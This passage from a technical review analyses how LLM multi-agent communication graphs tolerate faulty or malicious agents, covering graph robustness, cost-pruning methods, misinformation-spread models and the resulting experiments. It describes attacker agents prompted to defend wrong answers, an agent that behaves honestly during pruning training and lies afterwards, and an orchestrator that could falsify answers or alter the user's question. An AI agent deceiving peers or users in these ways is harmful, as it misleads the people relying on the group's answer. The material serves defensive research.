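(F + 1)-robustness does not guarantee that the reliable agents stay connected to each other after filtering, although Lee and colleagues conclude that they do. In a (2F + 1)-robust graph, information from at least one reliable agent can reach the other reliable agents through reliable agents alone, because the graph allows for F faulty neighbours and another F discarded messages. For F = 3, such a graph needs at least 13 agents.

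How much this matters depends on how well agents score answers. If agents could always tell right from wrong, a correct agent would never switch, and a mistaken one would switch as soon as it read a correct answer. One correct honest agent could then correct all the other honest agents on any graph where they stay connected, even a ring with one faulty agent, which isn't 2-robust. The robustness condition is therefore stricter than necessary when scoring is perfect. Meeting it doesn't keep honest agents correct when scoring is poor. In Ju and colleagues' debates, four agents on a complete graph met the condition for F = 1, but SAC still left the honest agents wrong on 63% of questions.

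Weak models may judge answers poorly for the same reason they answer poorly. The scoring prompt tells an agent to solve the problem first, so an agent that repeats its mistake will tend to score its own wrong answer high and a neighbour's correct answer low. Lee and colleagues identify this kind of overconfidence as a key way SAC can fail. On the 100 MATH problems, the weak GPT-3.5-turbo agents on the 18-link graph improved only from 22% to 26%, although each had strong neighbours that were right about 80% of the time. The score offers little protection against an error that all the models share, because each agent will see that the wrong answer matches its own.

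### Only dense graphs

Lee and colleagues tested SAC only on dense graphs. They checked that their random graphs were robust enough before using them, which for seven agents with F = 3 means 4-robust. Lee and Panagou proved that a 4-robust graph of seven agents has at least 18 of the 21 possible links. The three kinds of graph therefore differed by at most three links, so it isn't surprising that SAC performed similarly on all of them.

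A further test used nine agents, again with F = 3. The honest majority was right on 87–90% of 30 MATH problems under SAC and 23–43% under CP-WBFT. These graphs were also dense, with 30 of the 36 possible links in the minimal graph and 29 in one built by adding agents to a complete graph of seven.

Lee and colleagues tested only graphs that meet their condition, so their experiments can't show whether SAC needs it. Zheng and colleagues used sparse graphs, including chains, trees and stars, but their agents reported their confidence honestly and didn't try to mislead anyone. To find out whether a sparse graph is enough, someone would have to run SAC on one with attackers that write plausible wrong answers.

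## Can communication graphs pruned for cost meet the requirement?

Pruned graphs can meet the requirement, but current pruning methods aren't designed to ensure that they do. The pruned graphs that researchers have published with every link listed tolerate no Byzantine agents. With ten agents, a third of the links in the complete graph are enough to tolerate one fault, if they are in the right places. Pruning methods select links for accuracy and cost, so they can delete links needed for fault tolerance.

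### How the methods choose links

The simplest approach is to pick a sparse graph by hand and use it for every question. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), Li, Du and colleagues found that debating agents could each read only some of the other agents' responses and still answer about as accurately as on a complete graph, at lower cost. Later methods use example questions to learn which links to keep.

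AgentPrune, which Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cut the Crap*, works as follows:

1. Give every link in the starting graph a weight. Links within a round and links from one round to the next have separate weights.
2. On the first few questions, sample several graphs, with heavier links more likely to appear. Run the agents on each graph and score the answers.
3. Raise the weights of links that appear in successful graphs.
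4. Keep a fixed share of the links, starting with the heaviest. Delete the rest and use the remaining graph for all later questions.

The weights maximise

expected score − ‖S‖\*,

where S is the table of weights and ‖S‖\* is its nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values. The norm is there to make the graph sparser, and a further condition keeps the weights close to the starting graph.

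Zhang and colleagues added AgentPrune to two existing systems, each with five GPT-4 agents. In AutoGen, it cut prompt tokens by 28% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and by 36% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. In GPTSwarm, which also learns the links between its agents, it cut them by 68% and 73%. Accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less in all four cases. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Zhang and colleagues report reductions of about 40% for AutoGen and 61% for GPTSwarm, but the reductions calculated from their token counts are 12% and 75%.

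*G-Designer* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, generates a new graph for each question. A small neural network takes the question and a description of each agent's role as input and predicts which links will help. Its training rewards correct answers, sparse graphs and similarity to a simple starting graph, which was a chain in the experiments.

E2-Explainer prunes graphs that other methods have already produced. Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. To score a link, they run the agents on a training question five times with the link and five times without it. The link's score is

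0.8 × (loss of accuracy without the link) + 0.2 × (increase in how much the five final answers vary).

The method scales the second quantity to between 0 and 1 and counts a negative change as zero. It ranks the links by score, deletes the lowest, and can also delete the agents whose remaining links score lowest. A small network learns to imitate these choices from 40 questions per benchmark, so new questions don't need the repeated runs.

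By default, E2-Explainer removes 25% of the links and 20% of the agents. On graphs from four other methods, this pruning saved 20–26% of tokens and raised average accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Most of the saving came from removing agents. When Li and colleagues deleted 75% of the links in G-Designer's graphs but kept every agent, they saved only 5% of tokens, because every agent still had to read the question and write an answer.

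The table compares each method with the system it pruned, except G-Designer, which is compared with a complete graph of ten GPT-3.5 agents. The first three rows count only prompt tokens, and the others also count the tokens the models generated.

| Method | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy without pruning | Accuracy with pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPrune on AutoGen | MMLU | 28% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
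| AgentPrune on GPTSwarm | HumanEval | 73% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| G-Designer | MMLU | 47% | 72.2% | 74.5% |
| SafeSieve | HumanEval | 28% | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| E2-Explainer on G-Designer | Average of six benchmarks | 25% | 89.6% | 90.7% |

SafeSieve, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), starts from a complete graph. A language model first rates how well each pair of roles fits together, and the method then gives increasing weight to how often each link has contributed to a correct answer.

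In *Adaptive Graph Pruning for Multi-Agent Communication*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) choose both the agents and the links for each task to maximise accuracy minus a multiple of the number of tokens sent. They report using over 90% fewer prompt tokens than competing methods.

*M³Prune* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) adapts AgentPrune's objective to groups in which some agents read text and others look at images. It deletes links in several steps instead of all at once. With ten agents, it scored 97.4% on a set of science questions, compared with 93.7% for the best system with a fixed graph.

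### Redundancy and hubs

AgentPrune and M³Prune treat a link as redundant if the agents do at least as well without it. Fault tolerance depends on links that are redundant in this sense. To tolerate one fault, an agent may need to receive the same answer along three separate paths. If every relay is honest, all three copies match, and deleting any one path doesn't change the result. E2-Explainer would give the links on these paths a score near zero. They become useful only when a relay is faulty, which never happens in training with honest relays.

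The nuclear norm creates another problem because it favours hubs. Zhang and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found that graphs with low-rank adjacency matrices, which the norm encourages, resist attacks better. The table below gives the norm for four graphs of ten agents when every link works both ways and has weight 1.

| Graph | Links | Connectivity | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|
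| Star | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 12.9 |
| Petersen graph | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Complete graph | 45 | 9 | 18 |

The Petersen graph is two rings of five agents, 1–2–3–4–5 and 6–8–10–7–9, with each agent in the first ring linked to a partner in the second (1 with 6, 2 with 7, and so on). It has the fewest links that can give ten agents connectivity 3. Its penalty is nearly as large as that of the complete graph, which has three times as many links, while the star's penalty is less than half the ring's. The penalty therefore favours the star, the shape that one faulty agent can most easily break, but the accuracy term can outweigh the penalty, so AgentPrune won't always produce a star.

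SafeSieve is supposed to preserve connectivity. It picks a few central agents, groups the others around them, and first deletes low-scoring links between groups that don't involve a central agent. With ten agents, it picks three central ones. If it deletes all the links this rule allows, messages between groups can travel only through those three agents. They form a cut if at least two groups have other members, so the connectivity is at most 3 and the graph can tolerate at most one fault. With five agents, SafeSieve picks two central ones, and the same argument gives a tolerance of zero. The method may keep the graph connected, but it doesn't set a minimum size for the cuts.

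G-Designer's stated goal includes a penalty on how much the group's output changes under attack, but Zhang and colleagues leave that penalty out of the training loss. Including it would protect against the attacks used in training, which is a weaker aim than tolerating any f faulty agents.

### The connectivity of published graphs

Li and colleagues list every link for four example questions, so we can calculate the connectivity. In each graph that G-Designer produced, three agents form a triangle and the other one or two have no links to their peers. E2-Explainer then removed one agent from the triangle, leaving a single link. A separate model reads all the answers and makes the final decision.

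Without the deciding model, these graphs are disconnected even before pruning. If the deciding model counts as an agent, the connectivity is 1 both before and after pruning, since removing that model disconnects the others. None of these graphs can tolerate a Byzantine fault, and G-Designer's graphs couldn't tolerate one even before E2-Explainer pruned them.

Zhang and colleagues describe an even smaller graph. For a simple programming task, G-Designer kept two of five agents, an algorithm designer and a programmer, with a link from the designer to the programmer. Two agents cannot tolerate a Byzantine fault, however they are connected.

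One of the four examples also shows how a group with a small graph can give a wrong answer without an attacker. The question was who uses a "paddy wagon", and the group correctly chose "police officer" before pruning. After pruning, one agent took the phrase literally and chose "rice farmer", and the only agent that read its answer chose the same. The two agents without links both chose "police officer", but the deciding model picked "rice farmer". The two-to-two tie was misleading because one of the wrong answers probably came from the other. The models' outputs vary from run to run, so one example can't show that pruning caused the mistake.

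### Tests with one bad agent

Despite their low connectivity, pruned graphs do well in robustness tests. These tests usually compromise one agent.

- AgentPrune: on MMLU, an attack on one agent's instructions lowered a complete graph's accuracy from 83.1% to 78.4%, but only from 84.7% to 83.9% when AgentPrune had pruned the graph.
- G-Designer: with one of five agents attacked, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 84.2% on MMLU and from 95.0% to 92.5% on GSM8K. The MMLU test had 153 questions, so that drop is smaller than one question.
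- SafeSieve: malicious agents lowered average accuracy by 1.2 points on three tasks, compared with 4.6 for AgentPrune. The results for single tasks are inconsistent, however. Zhang and colleagues give the drop on MMLU as 2.9 points in one place and 1.2 in another.
- M³Prune: Zhang and colleagues replaced one agent at random with a malicious one. They report that groups with fixed graphs lost much of their accuracy, while theirs stayed stable.

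Pruning helps because it can cut off a faulty agent that gives wrong answers during training. Graphs that include the agent's links score worse, so the method lowers the weights of those links and eventually deletes them. Zhang and colleagues explain G-Designer's results this way. SafeSieve also uses a language model to look for suspicious roles at the start, and usually identifies malicious agents within 30 batches of questions.

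Training questions also have known answers, which can be used to identify the agents that make a group less accurate, whereas Dolev showed that messages alone may never reveal which agent is faulty.

A worst-case bound must hold even when the faulty agent doesn't reveal itself. An attacker can make an agent answer correctly during training and start lying afterwards. AgentPrune's training may last only five or ten questions, so the attacker wouldn't have to wait long. An attacker could also take over an honest agent that pruning has made essential, such as the programmer in G-Designer's two-agent graph.

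A more informative test would finish the pruning first, then compromise each remaining agent in turn and report the worst result. If ten agents remain, this takes ten runs to cover every single fault and 45 to cover every pair.

### What ten agents need

If each of ten agents needs k neighbours, the graph needs at least 5 × k links. If each message is 500 tokens long and neighbours read each other once per round, each link adds 1,000 prompt tokens per round. This figure excludes the question and each agent's instructions.

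| Faults tolerated | Point-to-point links, no signatures | Local broadcast | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 links, 15,000 tokens | 10 links, 10,000 tokens | 10 links, 10,000 tokens |
| 2 | 25 links, 25,000 tokens | 20 links, 20,000 tokens | 15 links, 15,000 tokens |
| 3 | 35 links, 35,000 tokens | 30 links, 30,000 tokens | 20 links, 20,000 tokens |

The complete graph has 45 links and uses 45,000 tokens. A star or any other tree has nine links and uses 9,000, and a ring has ten and uses 10,000. A ring tolerates one fault with signatures or local broadcast, but none without either. Under local broadcast, tolerating three faults requires connectivity 5 and six neighbours for each agent, so that entry is 30 links instead of 25.

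We can reach these minimums by arranging the agents in a circle and linking each one to the same number of nearest agents on both sides. If each agent needs an odd number of neighbours, we also link it to the one directly opposite. For example, ten agents with three neighbours each form a ring with five links across the middle.

A system can therefore cut message tokens by two-thirds and still tolerate one fault. The largest possible cut is 44% for two faults and 22% for three. Most of the savings in the pruning papers are two-thirds or less, so a method that chose its links differently could save about as much and still tolerate one fault.

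These minimums assume that agents can relay messages. Agents that only filter their neighbours' values may need more. The Petersen graph fails with a trimming filter, because each agent has only one link to the other ring and the two rings can stay at different values. The core network of Vaidya and colleagues works, but it takes 24 links because its three central agents are linked to each other and to the other seven.

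### Data links and prompt messages

The token counts so far cover only direct messages between neighbours. Dolev's protocol also relays messages between agents that are not directly linked, which is expensive if language models do the relaying.

On the Petersen graph, each round of a complete-graph protocol requires 90 messages. Thirty go directly between neighbours. The other 60 each travel along three separate paths, one with two steps and two with three, for eight deliveries per message. If each of the round's 510 deliveries added 500 tokens to a prompt, the round would use 255,000 tokens, over five times as many as on the complete graph.

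If programs relay the copies instead, none of those tokens reach a model. The 510 copies contain roughly a megabyte of text, which costs almost nothing to send over an ordinary network. Each agent's program can show the model only a few of the answers the program accepts. If each model reads three answers per round, prompts contain 15,000 tokens of messages.

A system can therefore have two communication graphs. The data graph shows which programs exchange messages directly, and its connectivity determines whether an agreement protocol can tolerate f faults. The prompt graph shows which answers each model reads, and it accounts for most of the cost. If programs handle the relaying and voting, pruning the prompt graph doesn't weaken the protocol. It can still affect the accuracy of the models' answers and how easily one model misleads another.

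When all the programs run on the same trusted network, there is little reason to prune the data graph. Keeping all 45 links makes relays unnecessary, and ten agents can then tolerate three Byzantine faults without signatures. Sparse data graphs matter more when agents belong to different organisations or can't all contact each other.

### The orchestrator as a one-agent cut

Many systems have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out tasks and collects the results. If the other agents communicate only through it, the graph is a star and the orchestrator alone is a cut.

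Even graphs that look dense often rely on one agent for the final answer. In the complete-graph baseline that Zhang and colleagues use, an extra agent reads all the answers and writes the final one. Within a round, each pair of agents has a link in only one direction so that the agents can answer in order, whereas in the complete graph of Dolev's theorem every pair can exchange messages both ways.

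Adding an orchestrator doesn't lower the connectivity among the other agents. If it has a link to every agent in the Petersen graph, the connectivity rises from 3 to 4. But a user who receives the result only from the orchestrator depends on its link to the orchestrator. A faulty orchestrator can report a false answer even if the ten agents have agreed on the right one. It can also change the user's question before passing it on, so the agents may agree on an answer to a different question.

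To avoid both problems, the user's program can send the question directly to every agent and collect the answers itself. Once the agents have run an agreement protocol, the program needs answers from only 2f + 1 of them and can accept the answer that at least f + 1 report. For one fault, that means two matching answers out of three. The orchestrator can still plan the work and suggest answers, but it no longer controls what the user receives. The user's program must be trustworthy, but this is easier to ensure for a short program that counts answers than for a language model that summarises them.

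### Measuring and repairing connectivity

A maximum-flow calculation finds how many separate paths connect two agents. Imagine sending as much water as possible from one to the other through pipes, when each agent in between can pass on only one unit. For agents s and t with no direct link, the procedure is:

1. Split every other agent into an entrance and an exit, and join them with a pipe of capacity 1.
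2. For each communication link, add pipes of unlimited capacity from each agent's exit to the other's entrance. Agents s and t remain whole.
3. Find the maximum flow from s to t. It equals the number of paths that share no relay, and also the size of the smallest cut between s and t.
4. Repeat for every pair without a direct link. The smallest result is the graph's vertex connectivity.

Ten agents have at most 45 pairs to test, so a computer can do this almost instantly, and standard graph libraries such as NetworkX include the calculation. For links that work in only one direction, we add only the pipe in that direction and test each pair both ways. At least 2f + 1 paths in both directions are enough for relaying, but agreement is sometimes possible with fewer, as Tseng and Vaidya showed with their two groups of seven.

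The calculation also shows where to add links. Starting from s, we follow every pipe that has room for more flow, and go backwards along pipes that already carry flow. If we can reach an agent's entrance but not its exit, that agent belongs to a smallest cut. A new link bypasses the cut only if it joins agents on opposite sides. We can add one such link, preferably between agents with few neighbours, and repeat until every cut has more than 2f agents.

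Suppose pruning has left ten agents in a star, and we want to tolerate one fault. Each outer agent has one neighbour and needs three, so we must add at least nine links. Joining the outer agents in a ring takes exactly nine and raises the connectivity to 3, for a total of 18 links. If pruning had left a chain instead, we would need to add only six links. We could join its ends and link each agent to the one five places along, which brings the total to the minimum of 15.

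A pruning method could also avoid the damage. It could go through the links from the lowest score to the highest and delete each one only if the connectivity stays at 2f + 1 or more. It would also have to keep at least 3f + 1 agents. For ten agents, this takes at most about 2,000 small flow calculations. The result may have a few more links than the minimum, because a different deletion order could have removed more. The method would still use the accuracy scores to decide which links to keep.

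## Do more links contain an error or spread it?

Whether more links contain an error or spread it depends on what agents do with the messages they read. In the agreement theorems, an added link never does harm. It can't lower the graph's connectivity, and honest agents can ignore whatever arrives on it and run the same protocol as before. But an LLM agent can't reliably ignore a message once the text is in its prompt. In several experiments, errors spread further when agents had more links, so some researchers recommend sparse graphs for safety as well as cost.

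### One attacker on five graphs

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected six copies of GPT-4o-mini in five graphs and made one or two of the copies attackers. The prompt gave each attacker a wrong answer and instructions to defend it as its own view and explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. The agents first answered alone, then went through nine rounds of reading their neighbours' answers and reasons and revising their own.

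The table gives the honest agents' final accuracy on 153 true-or-false statements, averaged over three runs. The fourth column counts the honest agents that read directly from the attacker when there was only one attacker.

| Graph of six | Links | Connectivity | Read the attacker | No attacker | One attacker | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, attacker at one end | 5 | 1 | 1 | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% |
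| Tree, attacker at the root | 5 | 1 | 2 | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | 2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% |
| Hub and ring, attacker at the hub | 10 | 3 | 5 | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | 5 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% |

Yu and colleagues call the fourth graph a star, but their efficiency and centrality figures for it fit a hub linked to each of five agents in a ring. That graph has ten links, while a plain star has five.

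Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected graphs are more vulnerable to misinformation. The chain's good results support this, but the last two rows suggest the opposite. In both of those graphs, all five honest agents read the single attacker. The complete graph has five extra links, all between honest agents, and its accuracy was 80%, compared with 67% for the hub and ring. When they repeated the test with Claude 3 Haiku, which is more easily misled, the complete graph again did better, though accuracy was very low in both (19% against 9%). So although links to an attacker do harm, links between honest agents can help them resist it.

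Another of their measurements casts doubt on the general rule. They ranked the five graphs by efficiency, which is higher when fewer steps separate the agents, and by final accuracy. If better-connected graphs were always more vulnerable, the two rankings would have a strong negative correlation on every task. The correlation was −0.20 on the true-or-false statements, −0.40 on commonsense questions and +0.80 on mathematics problems. These numbers show no consistent pattern, though five graphs are too few to conclude much from them.

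The chain probably did well because each agent has to accept a false answer before it can reach the next agent. The attacker's position at the end, where only one agent read its output, is a weaker explanation. When Yu and colleagues moved the attacker to second place on the commonsense questions, accuracy rose slightly, from 65.4% to 67.5%.

Whether an error spread also depended on what the attacker argued for, because the honest agents had to be willing to accept it. When a single attacker defended social stereotypes, the honest agents rejected them more than 99% of the time on every graph.

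### Corrections travel on the same links

*Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much one agent's answer, right or wrong, can change the group's. Six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles answered multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers started with a complete graph and removed links at random until only a chain was left. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the group had answered correctly, and checked whether the group's answer became wrong. They also gave one agent the correct answer on another 500 questions that the group had answered wrongly, and checked whether the group corrected its answer.

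Wrong and correct answers both had more effect in graphs with more links. A wrong answer had up to 19% less effect in the chain than in the complete graph, and a correct one had 10.5% more effect in the complete graph. The measure gives less weight to agents with many links, so it probably understates both differences. Accuracy was highest at a moderate density, where the graph blocked some errors but still passed on enough correct answers.

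Shen and colleagues infer that a good graph should give accurate agents many links and error-prone agents few. Learned pruning doesn't seem to achieve this, because the graphs that AgentPrune and a similar method produced did no better than random graphs of moderate density. Shen and colleagues' own method trains one small neural network to predict how errors spread on a chain and another to predict how correct answers spread on a complete graph, then combines the two predictions for each question. It averaged 91.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 90.0% for G-Designer.

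When they put an adversarial prompt into one agent, chains and trees lost up to 11.8% of their accuracy, although the earlier test had found the chain most resistant to errors. The attacked agent's position may explain the difference. An agent in a one-way chain has only one source, so if that source is bad, nothing else it reads will contradict it. An average over all positions can hide how much damage an attacker does from the most harmful one.

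### A second agent doing the same work

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared six existing systems instead of removing links from one. They made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into a fifth of the lines or sentences in its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts.

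| Structure | How messages travel | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some one way, some both ways, with a higher-level agent | 5.5% |
| Flat | Both ways between agents | 10.5% |
| Linear | One way, from each agent to the next | 23.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical structure, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, without explaining the difference.

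This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of links, because the systems also differ in size and in what each agent does. Outside programming, the linear and flat results come from one system each. The faulty agent in the linear systems was the one that wrote the code, and no other agent wrote its own version. In one hierarchical system, two debaters answered the same question and a judge compared their answers, so if one debater was faulty, the judge still had the other's answer to consider. Huang and colleagues think this is why the structure did well. But they never made the judge faulty, and a judge that decides alone is a one-agent cut.

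Huang and colleagues also changed how agents treated incoming messages while leaving every link in place. One linear system of three agents solved 76% of programming problems normally and 43% with a faulty coder. When the agents were told to challenge the messages they received, it solved 71%. Adding an inspector that checked and corrected every message raised this to 75%. The instruction alone recovered more than four-fifths of the loss, so the linear structure was vulnerable mostly because its agents accepted messages without challenging them.

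In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) studied a different threat, in which the agents work as designed but the user asks for something harmful. Most multi-agent arrangements were easier to misuse than a single agent, partly because an agent that receives only a small part of a task may not see that the whole is harmful. Adding or removing links doesn't reliably fix this. Attack success rates differed by up to 3.8 times between arrangements that handled ordinary tasks about equally well, and no arrangement was safest in every setting.

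### When an error multiplies

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, adapted a model of epidemics to ask when a graph has too many links. The model follows one false claim. At any moment, an agent is in one of four states:

- Susceptible: it hasn't met the claim and has no correction for it.
- Exposed: it has read the claim but hasn't repeated it.
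- Infectious: it is repeating the claim as true.
- Corrected: it has rejected the claim and still has the correction at hand.

An exposed agent either adopts the claim or rejects it. An infectious agent eventually receives a correction. A corrected agent can lose its correction and become susceptible again. A susceptible agent can also become corrected by checking the facts before it reads the claim.

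Two quantities summarise these steps when all agents behave alike. The first is

q = s × σ / (σ + ν),

where s is the probability that an agent has no correction before the claim arrives, σ is the rate at which exposed agents adopt the claim, and ν is the rate at which they reject it. So q is the chance that reading the claim leads an agent to adopt it. The second is τ, the expected number of exposures that one link carries during the whole time an agent is infectious. Faster correction makes τ smaller.

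If every agent has k neighbours, each infectious agent produces qτk new ones on average while the claim is still rare. The error multiplies if qτk is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the graph's spectral radius ρ takes the place of k. This is the largest eigenvalue of the table that has a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair. Imagine that every agent holds some copies of a message and, at each step, sends all of them to each of its neighbours. Over many steps, the total number of copies grows by an average factor of ρ per step. For six agents, ρ is 2 in a ring, about 2.2 in a star and 5 in a complete graph. The error multiplies when

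R = qτρ > 1.

The full model also lets each agent and link have its own rates. It uses a matrix in which the entry for reader i and sender j is i's chance of adopting the claim multiplied by i's exposure to j while j is infectious. R is the spectral radius of this matrix.

### Enough links to vote, few enough to stop an error

The model also gives a reason to have links. Each agent compares its own answer with its neighbours' answers and takes a majority vote. Niu and colleagues assume that all these answers are independent and equally likely to be right. With individual accuracy of 65%, the vote does this well:

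| Neighbours | Votes | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 65.0% |
| 2 | 3 | 71.8% |
| 4 | 5 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 9 | 82.8% |
| 14 | 15 | 88.7% |
| 16 | 17 | 90.1% |

Going from 14 neighbours to 15 doesn't help, because the sixteenth vote can only widen the majority or create a tie, which a coin toss settles. The smallest number of neighbours that reaches a target, k*, is 16 for a target of 90%.

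Every agent therefore needs at least k* neighbours. A graph's spectral radius is never less than the average number of neighbours, and the average is never less than the smallest number. So in any graph that meets the target, ρ is at least k* and R is at least qτk*. If qτk* is 1 or more, no graph can both meet the target and stop errors from multiplying. If it is less than 1, a graph in which every agent has exactly k* neighbours does both, provided that such a graph exists. For graphs in which all agents have the same number of neighbours k, the feasible range is

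k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ).

Niu and colleagues work through an example with 32 agents and τ = 0.12.

| Chance of adopting, q | 1/(qτ) | Feasible numbers of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

Each agent can have at most 31 neighbours, so in the first row even the complete graph is safe. In the second row, 16 neighbours each would take 256 links, about half of the 496 in the complete graph. The range disappears once q reaches about 0.52, because errors multiply when agents that adopt claims this readily have 16 neighbours each.

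Crossing the threshold makes an outbreak more likely but not certain. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread 500 times for each setting and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven of the 32 agents repeated the claim. With q = 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with 16 neighbours, where R is 0.64, and in 19.6% with 30 neighbours, where R is 1.2. In a group this small, a claim can by chance die out above the threshold or spread below it.

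### A fixed message budget

The upper limit on links assumes that every added link brings more exposure. Suppose instead that each sender has a fixed total exposure b to divide equally among its readers. With k readers, each link carries b/k, so an infectious agent produces

q × (b/k) × k = qb

new ones. The number of neighbours cancels out, and adding links no longer makes it easier for an error to start multiplying.

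This also holds when agents have different numbers of readers. If each column of a matrix lists one sender's shares, every column adds up to 1, and a non-negative matrix with this property always has a spectral radius of 1. So R equals qb for every graph in which each agent has at least one reader. In simulations with R fixed at 1.2, outbreaks occurred in 15.8% to 28.2% of runs, depending on the number of neighbours, because the threshold describes only how a claim starts to spread and not how far it gets.

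The usual form of debate has no such budget. Every reader gets the full answer, so an agent with more readers has more influence in total. A reader might give each message less attention when it has many, and the same algebra would apply if all readers divided a fixed amount of attention equally. But weaker messages should also make the vote less reliable. Niu and colleagues still count every neighbour as a full vote under the fixed budget, so their result doesn't show that extra links have no downside.

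### Does the model describe real agents?

Niu and colleagues tested the spreading half of the model with six instances of grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no questions. In each trial, one agent began by repeating a false answer. Every other agent had a private source that gave the correct answer and had a stated reliability. These agents saw the false report labelled as 80% reliable. Each of these agents had to decide once, when the false answer first reached it.

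| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours misled by the first agent | Share of exposed neighbours misled |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 0.667 | One third |
| 4 | 1.333 | One third |
| 5 (complete graph) | 1.667 | One third |

The test's design determined these numbers. The six private sources had reliabilities of 74%, 78%, 80%, 82%, 86% and 90%, and the agents followed the stated figures in all 420 decisions. Only the two agents whose sources were 74% and 78% reliable preferred the false report. That is a third of the six, and a third of 2, 4 and 5 neighbours gives exactly the results in the table. The test confirms that an error reaches more agents when its source has more readers. As Niu and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't measure how readily agents adopt each other's hallucinations in ordinary conversation.

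On 12 of the questions, the false answer was allowed to spread until it stopped. It misled 20% of the other agents on the ring and 33% on each of the denser graphs. The fifth neighbour did not change the final share of agents misled, because the false answer had already reached every agent that would accept it.

Other experiments give the model partial support. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted an equation of nearly the same form to errors spreading through groups of LLM agents. In the equation's simplest version, an error grows when the adoption rate times the spectral radius exceeds the rate at which agents drop the error. The fitted curves followed the observed ones closely, but fitting past runs is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. *Contagion Networks* (2026) made a prediction about three agents that judged each other's answers. The agents' preferences for certain styles of answer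 faded along a chain and grew when the agents were fully connected, as a spectral radius of 1.39 implied. However, the experiment tracked preferences rather than claims of fact.

The graph may also explain little of what happens in a particular case. *ValueFlow* (2026) changed the values that one agent expressed and measured the effect on the group's output. A predictor based on the graph and on how easily the agents' values shifted explained 12% of the variation across 144 combinations of value, graph and position.

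The results of Yu and colleagues conflict with the model more directly. The spectral radius is about 3.4 for the hub and ring and 5 for the complete graph, so the model predicts that the complete graph is more dangerous. But with one attacker, honest agents were more accurate in the complete graph than in the hub and ring on all three tasks. The model assumes that each exposure is equally likely to succeed, however many other neighbours contradict the claim. Each honest agent read four honest answers alongside the attacker's one in the complete graph, but only two in the hub and ring.

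*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) reports that 9.1% of claims were false in a ring, 12.6% in a complete graph and 13.9% in a graph with a few highly connected hubs. The method is too doubtful for these figures to count as evidence for sparse graphs. A message enters another agent's prompt with a probability that depends partly on the graph, so the set-up may have produced part of the effect. The counts are also inconsistent. Six agents answering for five rounds would produce 30 outputs per question in a single run, but the paper reports 24 per question despite describing 100 repetitions of each configuration. One table lists Qwen2.5-7B in place of Qwen3.8-Max, one of the three models, and the average "cascade size" reaches 7.6 in what appears to be a group of six.

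### Counting sources before adopting a claim

The agreement theorems establish what honest agents can achieve with the best protocol for their graph. The spreading half of Niu and colleagues' model describes what happens when a reader may adopt a claim after a single exposure. The same graph can therefore support agreement under the best protocol and still help an error spread when readers may adopt claims this easily.

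The six-agent complete graph in *NetSafe* meets the conditions of Dolev's theorem for one fault. The honest agents' first answers were right 94.1% of the time, but after nine rounds of reading and revising, their answers were right only 80.4% of the time. If a program had counted everyone's first answers, including the attacker's, the correct answer would have had at least four of the six votes on at least 85% of the statements, however the honest mistakes were distributed. The honest agents received enough information through their links to outvote the attacker, but no rule made them decide by majority vote.

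Dolev's protocol has such a rule: it requires f + 1 independent copies. Suppose agents similarly adopt and repeat a claim only after f + 1 neighbours have stated it. If at most f agents are faulty or start out believing a particular false claim, no other agent will adopt it, because the first to do so would need f + 1 neighbours already stating it, and at most f agents do. This holds however dense the graph is. In the grok-4.3 test, where one agent started the false answer, requiring two sources would have reduced the number of misled neighbours from 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 to zero.

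Links then help correct claims reach the threshold. Suppose f = 1, and agents 1 and 2 sit next to each other in a ring of six and know the correct answer, while the others have no answer yet. Agent 3 reads agents 2 and 4, so it has only one source and doesn't adopt the answer. Agent 6 also has only one source, so the answer doesn't spread. Now let each agent also read the agents two places away, which doubles the number of links to 12. Agents 3 and 6 each read both agent 1 and agent 2, so they adopt the answer, and agents 4 and 5 then have enough sources too. If any one of agents 3 to 6 is faulty, the other three still adopt the answer.

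An added link can still carry some risk because honest agents also make mistakes. Suppose each agent a reader hears from independently has a 5% chance of stating the same false claim. The table shows the chance that the reader adopts that claim. In the last column, f is the largest value that still guarantees f + 1 honest sources, so it rises with the number of agents read.

| Agents read | One source is enough | Two sources needed | f + 1 sources needed |
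|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.3% | 0.7% | 0.7% (f = 1) |
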